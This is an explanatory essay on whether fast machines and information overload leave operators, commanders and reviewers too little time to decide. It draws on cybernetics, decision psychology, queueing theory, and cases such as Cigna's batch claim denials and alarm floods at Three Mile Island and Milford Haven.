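# When information and events move faster than people can decide: military, financial and industrial operations

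## What the argument says

Plant operators, military commanders and market supervisors have to judge events as they happen. Since the middle of the twentieth century, writers on control theory, computing and war have argued that machines can work too fast for these people to keep up. According to this argument, sensors and software deliver more information than anyone can take in, events leave less time to act on it, and human control is reduced to formal approval or disappears. The argument applies mainly to mission-critical operations, in which a wrong or late decision can kill people, shut down a vital service or cause ruinous losses.

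The argument has five steps. Some are empirical claims that anyone could check by counting, timing and watching. Others hold only in certain circumstances.

1. Machines produce more information, and produce it faster, than the people responsible can process. (Empirical.)
2. Hazards or rivals make decisions due at that pace. (Conditional: a physical process or an opponent has to set the deadline. Where the people in charge can wait, the step fails.)
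3. The time for each decision falls. (Conditional: an organisation can still add staff, filter the flow or drop some of the decisions.)
4. People then approve what they have not examined, or hand the decision to a machine. (Empirical: this is a claim about behaviour.)
5. Errors spread before anyone can correct them. (Conditional: the actions must be hard to reverse, or the machines must react to one another, as trading programs did in the US stock market's flash crash of 2010.)

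The argument is weakest where it moves from volume to deadlines. Someone with ten thousand unread messages has no need to hurry unless delay has consequences outside the inbox. People who are short of time can also refuse to approve, stop the process, or accept a slower operation and its drawbacks, options that the argument tends to omit. Most of these options disappear in a runaway chemical reaction, but they remain under a work quota set by a manager, even though the quota may feel just as binding to the worker.

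### The time test

A single comparison decides whether the argument applies to a given case. A person can decide only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available.

The argument is based on comparing the time needed to decide with the time available. The time available runs from the first sign of an event to the last moment when a decision can still change the outcome.

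Suppose a pump that cools a chemical reactor fails, and a low-flow alarm sounds at once. The reactor is at 80°C and warms by 4 degrees a minute. At 120°C, ten minutes after the alarm, the reaction runs away. A backup pump can prevent this but takes two minutes to have an effect, so the operator has eight minutes from the alarm to get it running. The operator needs six minutes: 30 seconds to notice the alarm, three minutes to work out that the pump has failed, one minute to choose the backup and 90 seconds to start it.

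Scale, velocity and complexity each reduce the two minutes to spare. Scale is how much information there is, velocity is how fast it arrives, and complexity is how much of it a person must understand together to judge it.

| Change to the fault | Time needed | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 min | 8 min | In time |
| Scale: twenty other alarms to read first, 5 seconds each | 7 min 40 s | 8 min | In time, barely |
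| Complexity: three possible causes to tell apart, 2½ minutes more | 8 min 30 s | 8 min | Too late |
| Velocity: temperature and readings climb twice as fast | 6 min | 3 min | Too late |

Faster events can also lengthen the time people need to respond. If alarms arrive every four seconds and each takes five to read, the operator falls one second further behind with every alarm, and after sixty of them is a minute late. Delays from different sources add up, so an operator who can cope with twenty extra alarms may respond too late if they also spend half a minute unsure of the cause.

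The time needed varies between people and between shifts, so a night crew can take nine minutes even when the average is six. Having enough time also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since an operator with an hour to spare can still start the wrong pump.

### Where the person stands

Suppose the plant now buys software that detects the failed pump within a second. If the software gathers the readings and proposes starting the backup pump, but the operator formally decides, it is a decision support system. The operator is in the loop, because nothing happens until a person approves. The plant could instead let the software start the backup pump itself while the operator watches and can stop it, which puts the operator on the loop. In this second arrangement, people delegate in advance by setting conditions and letting the machine act whenever they are met.

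A human is out of the loop when no person can affect the action before it takes effect, even if someone formally has that role. The time test shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the software's remedy might be to add a chemical that stops the reaction and ruins the batch, after a 20-second countdown during which the operator can cancel. If the operator needs 30 seconds just to notice the alarm, they are on the loop according to the organisation chart but cannot cancel in time.

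A person in the loop may give only nominal approval, formally approving an action without the time, information or freedom to refuse it. But the same software could also help. A correct diagnosis in one second would save most of the three minutes the operator spent on understanding the problem, provided the operator can rely on it. An operator who has to redo the diagnosis to be sure of it would still need those three minutes.

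### Where the idea comes from

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave the problem a mathematical form with the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a game played on a table of letters. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column cross is the outcome. The regulator aims for as few different outcomes as possible, just as an autopilot should keep a flight smooth in any wind.

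Ashby then ruled out the easy tables by requiring that no letter appear twice in the same column. With nine rows and three columns, any one letter can appear at most three times, once per column, so it can cover at most three of the nine rows. The regulator therefore cannot get below three different outcomes, however well it plays. For any such table the minimum is the number of rows divided by the number of columns. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

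variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

With sixteen possible faults (four bits) and four possible responses (two bits), at least two bits of variation remain, so there are at least four possible outcomes at the plant instead of the one intended.

Time matters because of a corollary in which Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. An operator who has a switch for every fault but cannot tell the faults apart before the deadline has, in practice, fewer responses than switches, and adding more switches does not help.

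People often quote the law in a stronger form than Ashby proved, saying that a controller must match the variety of its surroundings. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects this version because it leaves out buffering, in which a system absorbs disturbance without responding. Its example is a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment although it can only increase or decrease its random movement. Ashby himself accounted for buffering by subtracting an extra term. In the invented plant, a larger reserve of coolant would serve the same purpose as a quicker operator. Ashby was also clear that the law is a theorem about arrangements in a table and does not depend on experiment. It proves that a limit exists but doesn't show whether any actual control room has reached it.

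In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people may be too slow to control their machines (Wiener, 1960). He granted that they might in principle come to understand whatever a machine does, but perhaps only long after it had finished, when criticism would be useless. Because people are slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He therefore rejected the inference that people can interfere with a machine at any time because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in.

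Wiener's most useful point is that people may have the power to stop a machine and "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Human action depends on feedback, he argued. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no signals about where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. In terms of the time test, a stop button shortens only the time to act.

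One of Wiener's examples shows that the danger does not depend on raw speed. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is ample time to decide, but the owner saw the sign too late. Wiener therefore described the danger as a mismatch between two time scales, and added that it arises whichever system is faster. He concluded that when an action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to step in, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want.

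Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that newspapers took up the warning. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in an extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either specified in advance by the programmer or derived from those by rules the programmer also wrote. In later comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called the later Wiener's concern with automation "almost paranoid" and still judged his fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done.

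The two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel addressed where a machine's purposes come from, and his answer can be entirely right without solving the timing problem, because an operator may be unable to correct in four seconds a purpose that a programmer fixed last year. Samuel accepted the premise about speed in 1981, when he credited computers with a million-fold advantage over the brain. His reply does weaken the final step of the argument. If people specify the rules well enough beforehand, fast action without supervision need not produce errors, and the dispute becomes one about how well they can specify them.

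The account of overload comes from Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) observed that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so an abundance of information means a shortage of attention. His example, which Caulfield (2018) retells in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, was a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who received the messages, including the foreign minister, could read everything the printers would produce.

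Simon thought overload could be avoided. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist (2015), a new computer or department relieves an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. The first step of the argument therefore depends on how machines are designed, since they can also reduce what people have to read. He also thought ordinary people had defences, and cited his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman, which moves the deadline to the next day. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, a discussant at the same session, added that attention is a chain of operations. A person must recognise what matters, track it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result, so a filter that speeds up only the first step leaves the others as slow as before.

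None of these three made much of an opponent who gains by being quicker. That part of the argument comes mostly from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. His observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, describes how a person takes in events, fits them into a picture of the situation, chooses and acts, with the results feeding into the next round. In slides reproduced on Slightly East of New (2010), a website on his work, Boyd advised working at a faster tempo than the adversary or getting "inside" the adversary's cycle. The quicker side gains because the slower side becomes confused and cannot form a picture that keeps up with events. The time available to one side therefore depends on the other's pace, and a commander can decide promptly and still be acting on a situation that has passed.

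Popular accounts reduce John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to a four-stage sequence to run as fast as possible. Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) says that Boyd used the phrase from the 1970s but defined it on paper only in January 1996, and adds that a simple sequence would have needed no explanation.

Current versions of the argument vary considerably in strictness. Axios' *The age of post-processable velocity* (August 2026) uses its title phrase for change too fast for any person, company, market or government to absorb and answer in real time. Its evidence is largely the writer's own sense that his company's outlook is clear for six weeks at most. This is a claim about planning, and the time test can't be applied to it because it includes no event or deadline. Dominika Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in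 future algorithmic warfare* (2026) is more guarded about novelty, and argues that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation but no new kind of vulnerability.

An opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief in 2026 comes closest to setting out all five steps. Its author argues that software can cut the time spent observing and orienting almost to zero, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide, and a rival who removes that person runs orders of magnitude faster. A reviewer who redoes the machine's work loses most of the benefit of having the machine, but skipping that work removes much of the reason for having a reviewer. Under pressure, review becomes rubber-stamping, which takes time and adds no safety. The author limits the claim to certain contested operations, chiefly in cyber defence, and grants that reviewers elsewhere still catch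 errors that software misses.

One of the piece's examples complicates its case because approval was nominal even though no fast machine was involved. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and had American "digital escorts" enter the changes for them. Human engineers wrote the changes, but the escorts often lacked the expertise to understand them and approved them anyway. Finding nominal approval in a military or industrial operation therefore does not by itself show that speed was the cause.

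## How much a person can take in and decide

Blaming speed for a careless approval requires knowing how long a careful one would have taken. Psychologists have measured parts of that time since the nineteenth century. Their measurements are good for simple choices but much poorer for judgement, which takes up most of the time in a control room.

### Ten bits per second

The best-known recent estimate of how fast people process information is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister (2024) reached it in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* by reviewing laboratory experiments, typing speeds and the records of competitive games. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick out one possibility among 1,024.

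They count only differences between actions that matter to the task. A fast typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. With about 30 characters to choose from, each keystroke might seem to carry five bits, but English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one. The typist's rate is then

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The force of each keystroke does not count, because it does not change the text. Expert typists also rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

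The figure is low even when finger speed plays no part. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube first and then solve it without seeing it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied his cube for roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, before making any solving moves. Rates for the other tasks in the review vary more than a reader would expect from the headline number.

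| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a cube before a blindfold solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The estimates differ partly because of how the bits are counted. Zheng and Meister point out that the 39 bits per second for speech include much of the redundancy of language, and they estimate 13 for following a talk in English. Several of the other figures come from champions, so an ordinary operator at the end of a shift is probably slower.

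The senses can deliver information far faster than people can use it. A single cone, one of the light-sensitive cells in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. People use roughly one part in 100 million of what their senses could deliver. That ratio is a poor measure of overload because it is the same for someone looking out of a train window as for an operator facing many alarms at once.

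People think about one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could weigh them all at once would have a large advantage. An operator who gets two alarms at once also deals with them one at a time.

Critics have mostly objected to what the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the case for conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in a higher figure, estimates that body posture alone accounts for about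 465 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. A fair count would be lower because posture, like English, is predictable, and a knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts the number and reads it as the rate at which people update their high-level choices. On this reading, it includes the decision to turn one face of a cube but not the work of gripping the cube, balancing it and correcting the movement by touch. Jiang adds that a few words can convey a great deal between people who share a background. "Same as Tuesday" contains few bits, but it may tell a colleague which pump has failed and what to do about it.

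For the time test, the rate of 10 bits per second gives little more than a minimum time. Choosing one of eight remedies takes three bits, or 0.3 seconds at the typist's rate. The operator in the reactor example needed three minutes to diagnose the fault and another minute to choose a remedy. The operator spent nearly all of that time working out what the readings meant, which a rate in bits per second does not measure.

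### Choosing among known options

Psychologists have a law for the time people take to choose between options they already know. In 1952 W. E. Hick had people press a key to match whichever of two to ten lamps lit up, and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the work in 1953 with the choices expressed in bits, which turned the curve into a straight line. For n equally likely choices the Hick-Hyman law is

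reaction time = a + b log₂(n + 1).

Here a is the time for seeing the signal and moving the finger, and b is the extra time for each bit. The "+ 1" allows for one more possibility, that no lamp has lit yet. The experiments that Zheng and Meister review found a rate of about 5 bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds. If a is also 0.2 seconds, one lamp takes 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 seconds. Three lamps take 0.6 seconds, seven take 0.8 and fifteen take 1.0, so going from seven options to fifteen adds only 0.2 seconds.

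The law has exceptions even among simple choices. Practice reduces how much extra options slow a response, and so does a natural match between signal and response. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name*, note that eye movements do not slow down at all as the number of options grows.

The Hick-Hyman law also has little to do with judgement. Hick's volunteers knew every option beforehand, could see which lamp was lit, and had one correct key to press for it. When the reactor fault had three possible causes instead of one, the operator took another two and a half minutes to tell them apart. Under the law, the two extra options would add a fifth of a second. An interface designer can use the law to arrange buttons, but using it to set a deadline for reviewing a recommendation would leave people far too little time.

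### Trading accuracy for time

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists explain this speed-accuracy trade-off with models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then makes a choice. A lower threshold makes decisions faster, but a few misleading pieces of evidence can be enough to reach it.

Suppose an operator has to tell a failed pump from a faulty sensor, and each reading points to the true cause seven times in ten. The operator keeps count and decides when one cause is ahead by k readings. The chance of a wrong decision is then

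1 / (1 + (0.7/0.3)ᵏ).

| Lead required (k) | Average number of readings | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 16% |
| 4 | 9.3 | 3% |
| 6 | 14.8 | 0.6% |

If each reading takes ten seconds, an operator who waits for a lead of four needs about a minute and a half on average. If told to decide in half the time, the operator can settle for a lead of two and will usually finish in time. They will also make about five times as many errors, which a log of response times would not show.

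This complicates the time test, because the "time needed" depends on how many errors are acceptable. It also means that hurried people may meet every deadline but be wrong more often. Extra time helps only if the evidence is informative. If each reading is right only half the time, decisions will be no better than a coin toss, whatever the threshold.

Researchers fit such models mainly to decisions that take about a second, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting. An operator diagnosing a fault also has to choose which reading to look at next, and readings from one failing sensor tend to be wrong together. Faster decisions probably bring more errors in a control room too, but the percentages from these experiments would not apply there.

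### Holding on and keeping watch

Counting up evidence requires remembering it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued for about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. An operator comparing three possible causes on four readings each has twelve facts to remember, and will have to look some of them up again.

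Interruptions make this worse. In *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items* (1959), Lloyd and Margaret Peterson gave volunteers three letters to remember, then had them count backwards. After 18 seconds, most had forgotten the letters. An alarm that interrupts a diagnosis can therefore delay it by more than the five seconds the alarm takes to read.

The limit applies to chunks, however, and a single chunk can hold a lot of information. Unlike a beginner, a chess master sees twenty pieces as a handful of familiar formations. Experienced operators can group readings in the same way if they have seen the pattern before.

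People also miss signals when nothing happens for long periods. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch, and published the results as *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in steps, one a second, and pressed a key when they saw it make a double jump, which it did about a dozen times in half an hour. During a two-hour watch, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Most of the decline came early, and a half-hour rest largely restored their performance.

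This vigilance decrement affects the time to notice, which is the first term of the time test. If the operator doesn't see the signal in the time available, the other terms no longer matter. Mackworth's pointer was duller than most control rooms and his signals were faint, so his exact percentages apply only to his apparatus. A loud alarm for every fault would remove the need to keep watch, but too many alarms soon bring back the problem of too many signals. Reliable automation can make keeping watch harder, because the more rarely it fails, the more the supervisor's job resembles staring at Mackworth's pointer.

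### One operator, several machines

A manager who wants one person to supervise several drones or robots can start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right. The number of machines one person can handle, the fan-out, is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. While it flies, the operator can attend to 60/15 = 4 others, so one operator can handle five drones in total.

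Five drones at 15 seconds each fill the whole 75-second cycle, so the operator has no free time. The formula leaves out the possibility that a drone needs help while the operator is busy with another, and the time it takes to remember what each one was doing. If the operator needs 15 extra seconds to remember at every switch, each drone takes 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated an operator controlling several identical, independent drones. When they included the time drones spend waiting for the operator, the predicted number that one person could control fell by up to 67%. Course slides from MIT divide this waiting into the time a drone waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, the time it spends in the queue, and the time before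 the operator responds to a new situation. Most of the delay in the simulation came from operators losing track of the situation.

They also examined management by exception, in which the software carries on unless the operator steps in. Predicted capacity fell by 36% because operators were slow to realise that a drone needed them, even though few drones required a response and most of the queue should have disappeared. Being on the loop instead of in it spared operators the routine approvals, but they still had to keep up with events.

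Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel on a two-screen simulation with 8, 12 or 16 missiles already in flight. The missiles flew themselves, but operators had to redirect them to urgent targets that appeared during the mission while also handling secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, three measures of performance dropped significantly, and so did the operators' awareness of the situation.

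Cummings and Guerlain linked the decline to how busy the operators were, and proposed that performance would fall markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. They saw a similar pattern in studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. By this rule, the drone operator should have three machines, which take up 60% of the cycle. Four would take up 80%, and the five that the formula allows would take up all of it. People need some spare time to look around, and cases also start to queue well before a reviewer is fully busy.

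The 70% figure is tentative because it comes from a simulation of one task with three workloads. Adding missiles kept operators busier but also gave them more to keep track of, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The figure is still a safer planning rule than the fan-out formula, which in effect assumes an operator who is busy 100% of the time. Giving people too few machines also causes problems, because someone with almost nothing to do tends to miss signals, as the people watching Mackworth's dial did.

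### How experts decide quickly

Some people seem able to make good decisions quickly, although the evidence so far suggests that careful decisions are slow. In 1986 Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions outside the laboratory, and two colleagues investigated how commanders of firefighting companies make good decisions without time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, and it was enough. The researchers had expected them to compare two instead of many.

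Klein called this the recognition-primed decision. A commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, thinks of a suitable response and imagines carrying it out. If it would work, they do it. If it has a flaw, they modify it or move on to the next most plausible response. They need to hold only one plan in memory at a time, rather than all five if they were comparing five plans. The commanders had learned these patterns over more than a decade. Chess masters, by one estimate, can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

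Such findings contradict the simple claim that people are too slow for urgent decisions, but they don't show how often the commanders were right. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and a history of good outcomes, and rarely compare the experts' decisions with the best possible ones.

Daniel Kahneman, who spent his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein for several years to find out when quick expert judgement deserves trust. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their 2009 paper, adopts Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". They agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

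Burning buildings meet the conditions for skilled intuition fairly well, because there are usually signs before a floor collapses. Share prices fail to meet them, since any public information that could predict a price would already be reflected in it. Kahneman and Klein count warfare as regular but uncertain, like poker, where good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing a win. In all of these settings, people can feel sure of an intuition whether or not they have the skill, and they cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions are skilled.

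Giving a human reviewer more time may not help much when the available cues are only weakly predictive. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. People also do worse than machines in very predictable settings, because their attention occasionally lapses. Kahneman and Klein still wanted people to supervise the algorithms, but warned that supervisors tend to become passive.

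Machine-generated cases can meet the two conditions, but often fail one or both. A plant operator is in a good position because chemistry is regular, the temperature shows within minutes whether a remedy worked, and a simulator can provide practice on rare faults. An analyst reviewing alerts about possible network intruders is in a worse position, because they may never learn whether an alert they dismissed was genuine, and a software update may change what a risk score of 80 means just as they have learned to interpret it. A market supervisor is somewhere between the two, because nobody can reliably predict prices but a malfunctioning trading program may leave recognisable signs.

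Filtering can also make experience less useful. If software handles the familiar cases and passes on the rest, the expert gets mostly cases that match no pattern, and no longer sees the ordinary ones that would keep the patterns fresh in memory. Klein argues that real experts notice when a case is strange and deliberately search for an explanation. This skill is valuable, but the search is slow.

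An average response time can hide the cases that take too long. Suppose an experienced operator recognises nine faults out of ten in 20 seconds each, and needs ten minutes to work out the tenth. The average is 78 seconds, well within an eight-minute deadline, but the operator will still be too late for the tenth fault.

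## When cases arrive faster than people can review them

While an operator spends ten minutes on an unfamiliar fault, the next alarm waits. The time test applies to one event at a time, but most reviewers face a stream of cases, and a case can miss its deadline before anyone opens it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the likely length of that wait.

### A queue with one reviewer

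The arrival rate is the average number of cases that come in per hour. The service rate is the number a reviewer can handle per hour when there is always another case waiting. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. Suppose cases arrive at random, the time each one takes also varies at random, and a single reviewer takes them in order. Then

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate),

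which includes both the wait and the review.

A reviewer who handles 10 cases an hour spends six minutes on each. At 8 arrivals an hour, a case takes 1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 hours on average, and 24 of those 30 minutes are waiting. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, a case takes 1 / (10 − 9.5) = 2 hours on average. At 12 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by two cases an hour for as long as the rate continues, so there is no average to calculate.

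| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean time in the system | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 min | 0.7% |
| 7 | 70% | 20 min | 5% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 min | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 h | 37% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 h | 61% |
| 12 | 120% | keeps growing | eventually all |

Delays build up well before the reviewer runs out of capacity because random arrivals come in clumps, and the reviewer cannot use quiet periods to work on cases that have not arrived yet. If a decision is worthless after an hour, a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time will decide most cases too late, even while keeping up with the workload on average.

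Cases wait longer on average when some take much more time to review than others. Suppose an experienced operator recognises nine out of ten faults within 20 seconds but needs ten minutes for the other one. If faults arrive at random and keep the operator busy only half the time, each fault waits an average of nearly four minutes before the operator starts on it. If every fault took the average of 78 seconds, the wait would be 39 seconds.

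With 12 cases arriving an hour, adding a second reviewer would cut the average time to finish a case, including the wait, to a little over nine minutes. The third step of the argument, that the time for each decision falls, therefore depends on whether the organisation can find another trained person in time. Even a short surge leaves a backlog. After three hours at 12 arrivals an hour, a single reviewer has six cases waiting and needs about three more hours to clear them once arrivals fall to 8 an hour.

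### What organisations do with the excess

An organisation that cannot hire people or slow the arrivals has to change how it handles cases. Each change tends to produce its own kind of error. The examples below use the same reviewer with 12 arrivals an hour.

| Response | What the reviewer does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Takes cases in order; after eight hours, 16 are waiting and the last has over an hour and a half to go | A sound decision about a situation that has changed |
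| Drop | Leaves 4 cases an hour unanswered | Nobody responds to the real cases among them |
| Sample | Checks 8 of the 12 at random and lets the rest through | A third of the bad cases pass |
| Bundle | Approves cases in groups of six | One bad case passes with five good ones |
| Shorten | Spends 4 min 17 s on each case, which restores the half-hour average | More wrong decisions, though they arrive on time |
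| Filter | Reads only the 8 that software ranks highest | Misses that no person ever sees |

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think soldiers would improvise several of these responses. The title of their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. In it, two women wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt, fall behind, and hide the surplus in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and orders the belt to run faster.

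Hill and Gerras expect officers with a backlog of machine recommendations to bundle many small ones into a single higher-level approval, or to accept them without proper scrutiny. Bundling in effect moves officers from in the loop to on the loop, because they approve a package whose contents the machine chose. Officers may also change the software's settings without permission, such as by extending the time allowed for a decision or letting the machine handle more cases alone.

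The essay makes a prediction from the psychology of people whose actions conflict with their beliefs, and it includes no measurements of officers at work. Hill and Gerras also assume that help will be hard to find because everyone will be overloaded at once. That may be true in a major battle, but their argument depends heavily on it, because a second reviewer shortens a queue so much. Their comparison is more convincing about the supervisor, who judged the work by a count of finished chocolates and could not tell from it how the women had finished them.

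Health insurance has already seen bundling on a large scale. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software compared each treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials for mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

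Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described the process as simple code matching, without artificial intelligence, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the check took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and the vast majority of claims checked were paid automatically. It also said that denials from the process made up less than 1% of all its claims. These points limit the harm the process could do, but Cigna gave no figure of its own for how long a doctor spent on a denial.

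Cigna set the pace of its reviews itself. The patients had already been treated, and the company could have taken longer, hired more doctors or paid the claims. Reviewing each of the 300,000 denials for six minutes would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 90 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team behind the system, told ProPublica that hiring many more doctors would be inefficient, and that Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per denial.

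Appeals could have revealed wrong denials, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Appeals seem to be even rarer across the industry. PBS reported, from federal data, that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials US insurers issued in 2021. Cigna refused to cover one patient's $350 vitamin D test, and he won his case seven months after the test, when an outside doctor read his records. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that an insurer's reviewers are making few mistakes.

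### How one fault becomes a flood

Operators in an industrial control room face a real deadline, and the cases often arrive together because they have the same cause. When the cooling pump in the invented plant stops, one alarm reports the stopped pump, and others report low flow and low pressure in the cooling line. The reactor's temperature and pressure then each pass a "high" limit and soon afterwards a "high-high" limit. If a safety system cuts off the feed, the tank upstream fills and the column downstream runs low, which sets off their alarms too. A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times, which engineers call chattering.

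The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, so it underestimates these bursts. Adding a second operator also helps less than adding a second reviewer of insurance claims, who can simply take half the pile. If two operators each read half the alarms, both may miss that one pump caused them all.

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) cites an estimate, based on video recordings of simulator training, that operators need about 49 seconds per alarm. An alarm flood is usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Ten alarms would take an operator about 490 of those 600 seconds, or 82% of the time.

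The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made alarm overload widely known. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. The operators took over two hours to stop the leak by closing another valve, and the reactor core partly melted.

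Besides facing too many alarms, the operators had misleading evidence about the component that mattered most. A light on the panel went out when the relief valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators might have got the diagnosis wrong even without the alarms, but the alarms made it harder to find the other signs that contradicted the light.

The figures from the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales are more extreme. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before the explosion on 24 July 1994, or one every 2.3 seconds. At 49 seconds each, those alarms would take one person about three and three-quarter hours, roughly ten times as much work as the two operators could do in the time they had. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* adds that most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority,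 although many were only informative. The operators could not tell from the priority which ones to read first.

By then, however, the best chance to prevent the explosion had probably passed. Lightning had disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators had hours to respond after that first sign of trouble. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators were badly overloaded at the end partly because the plant was still running.

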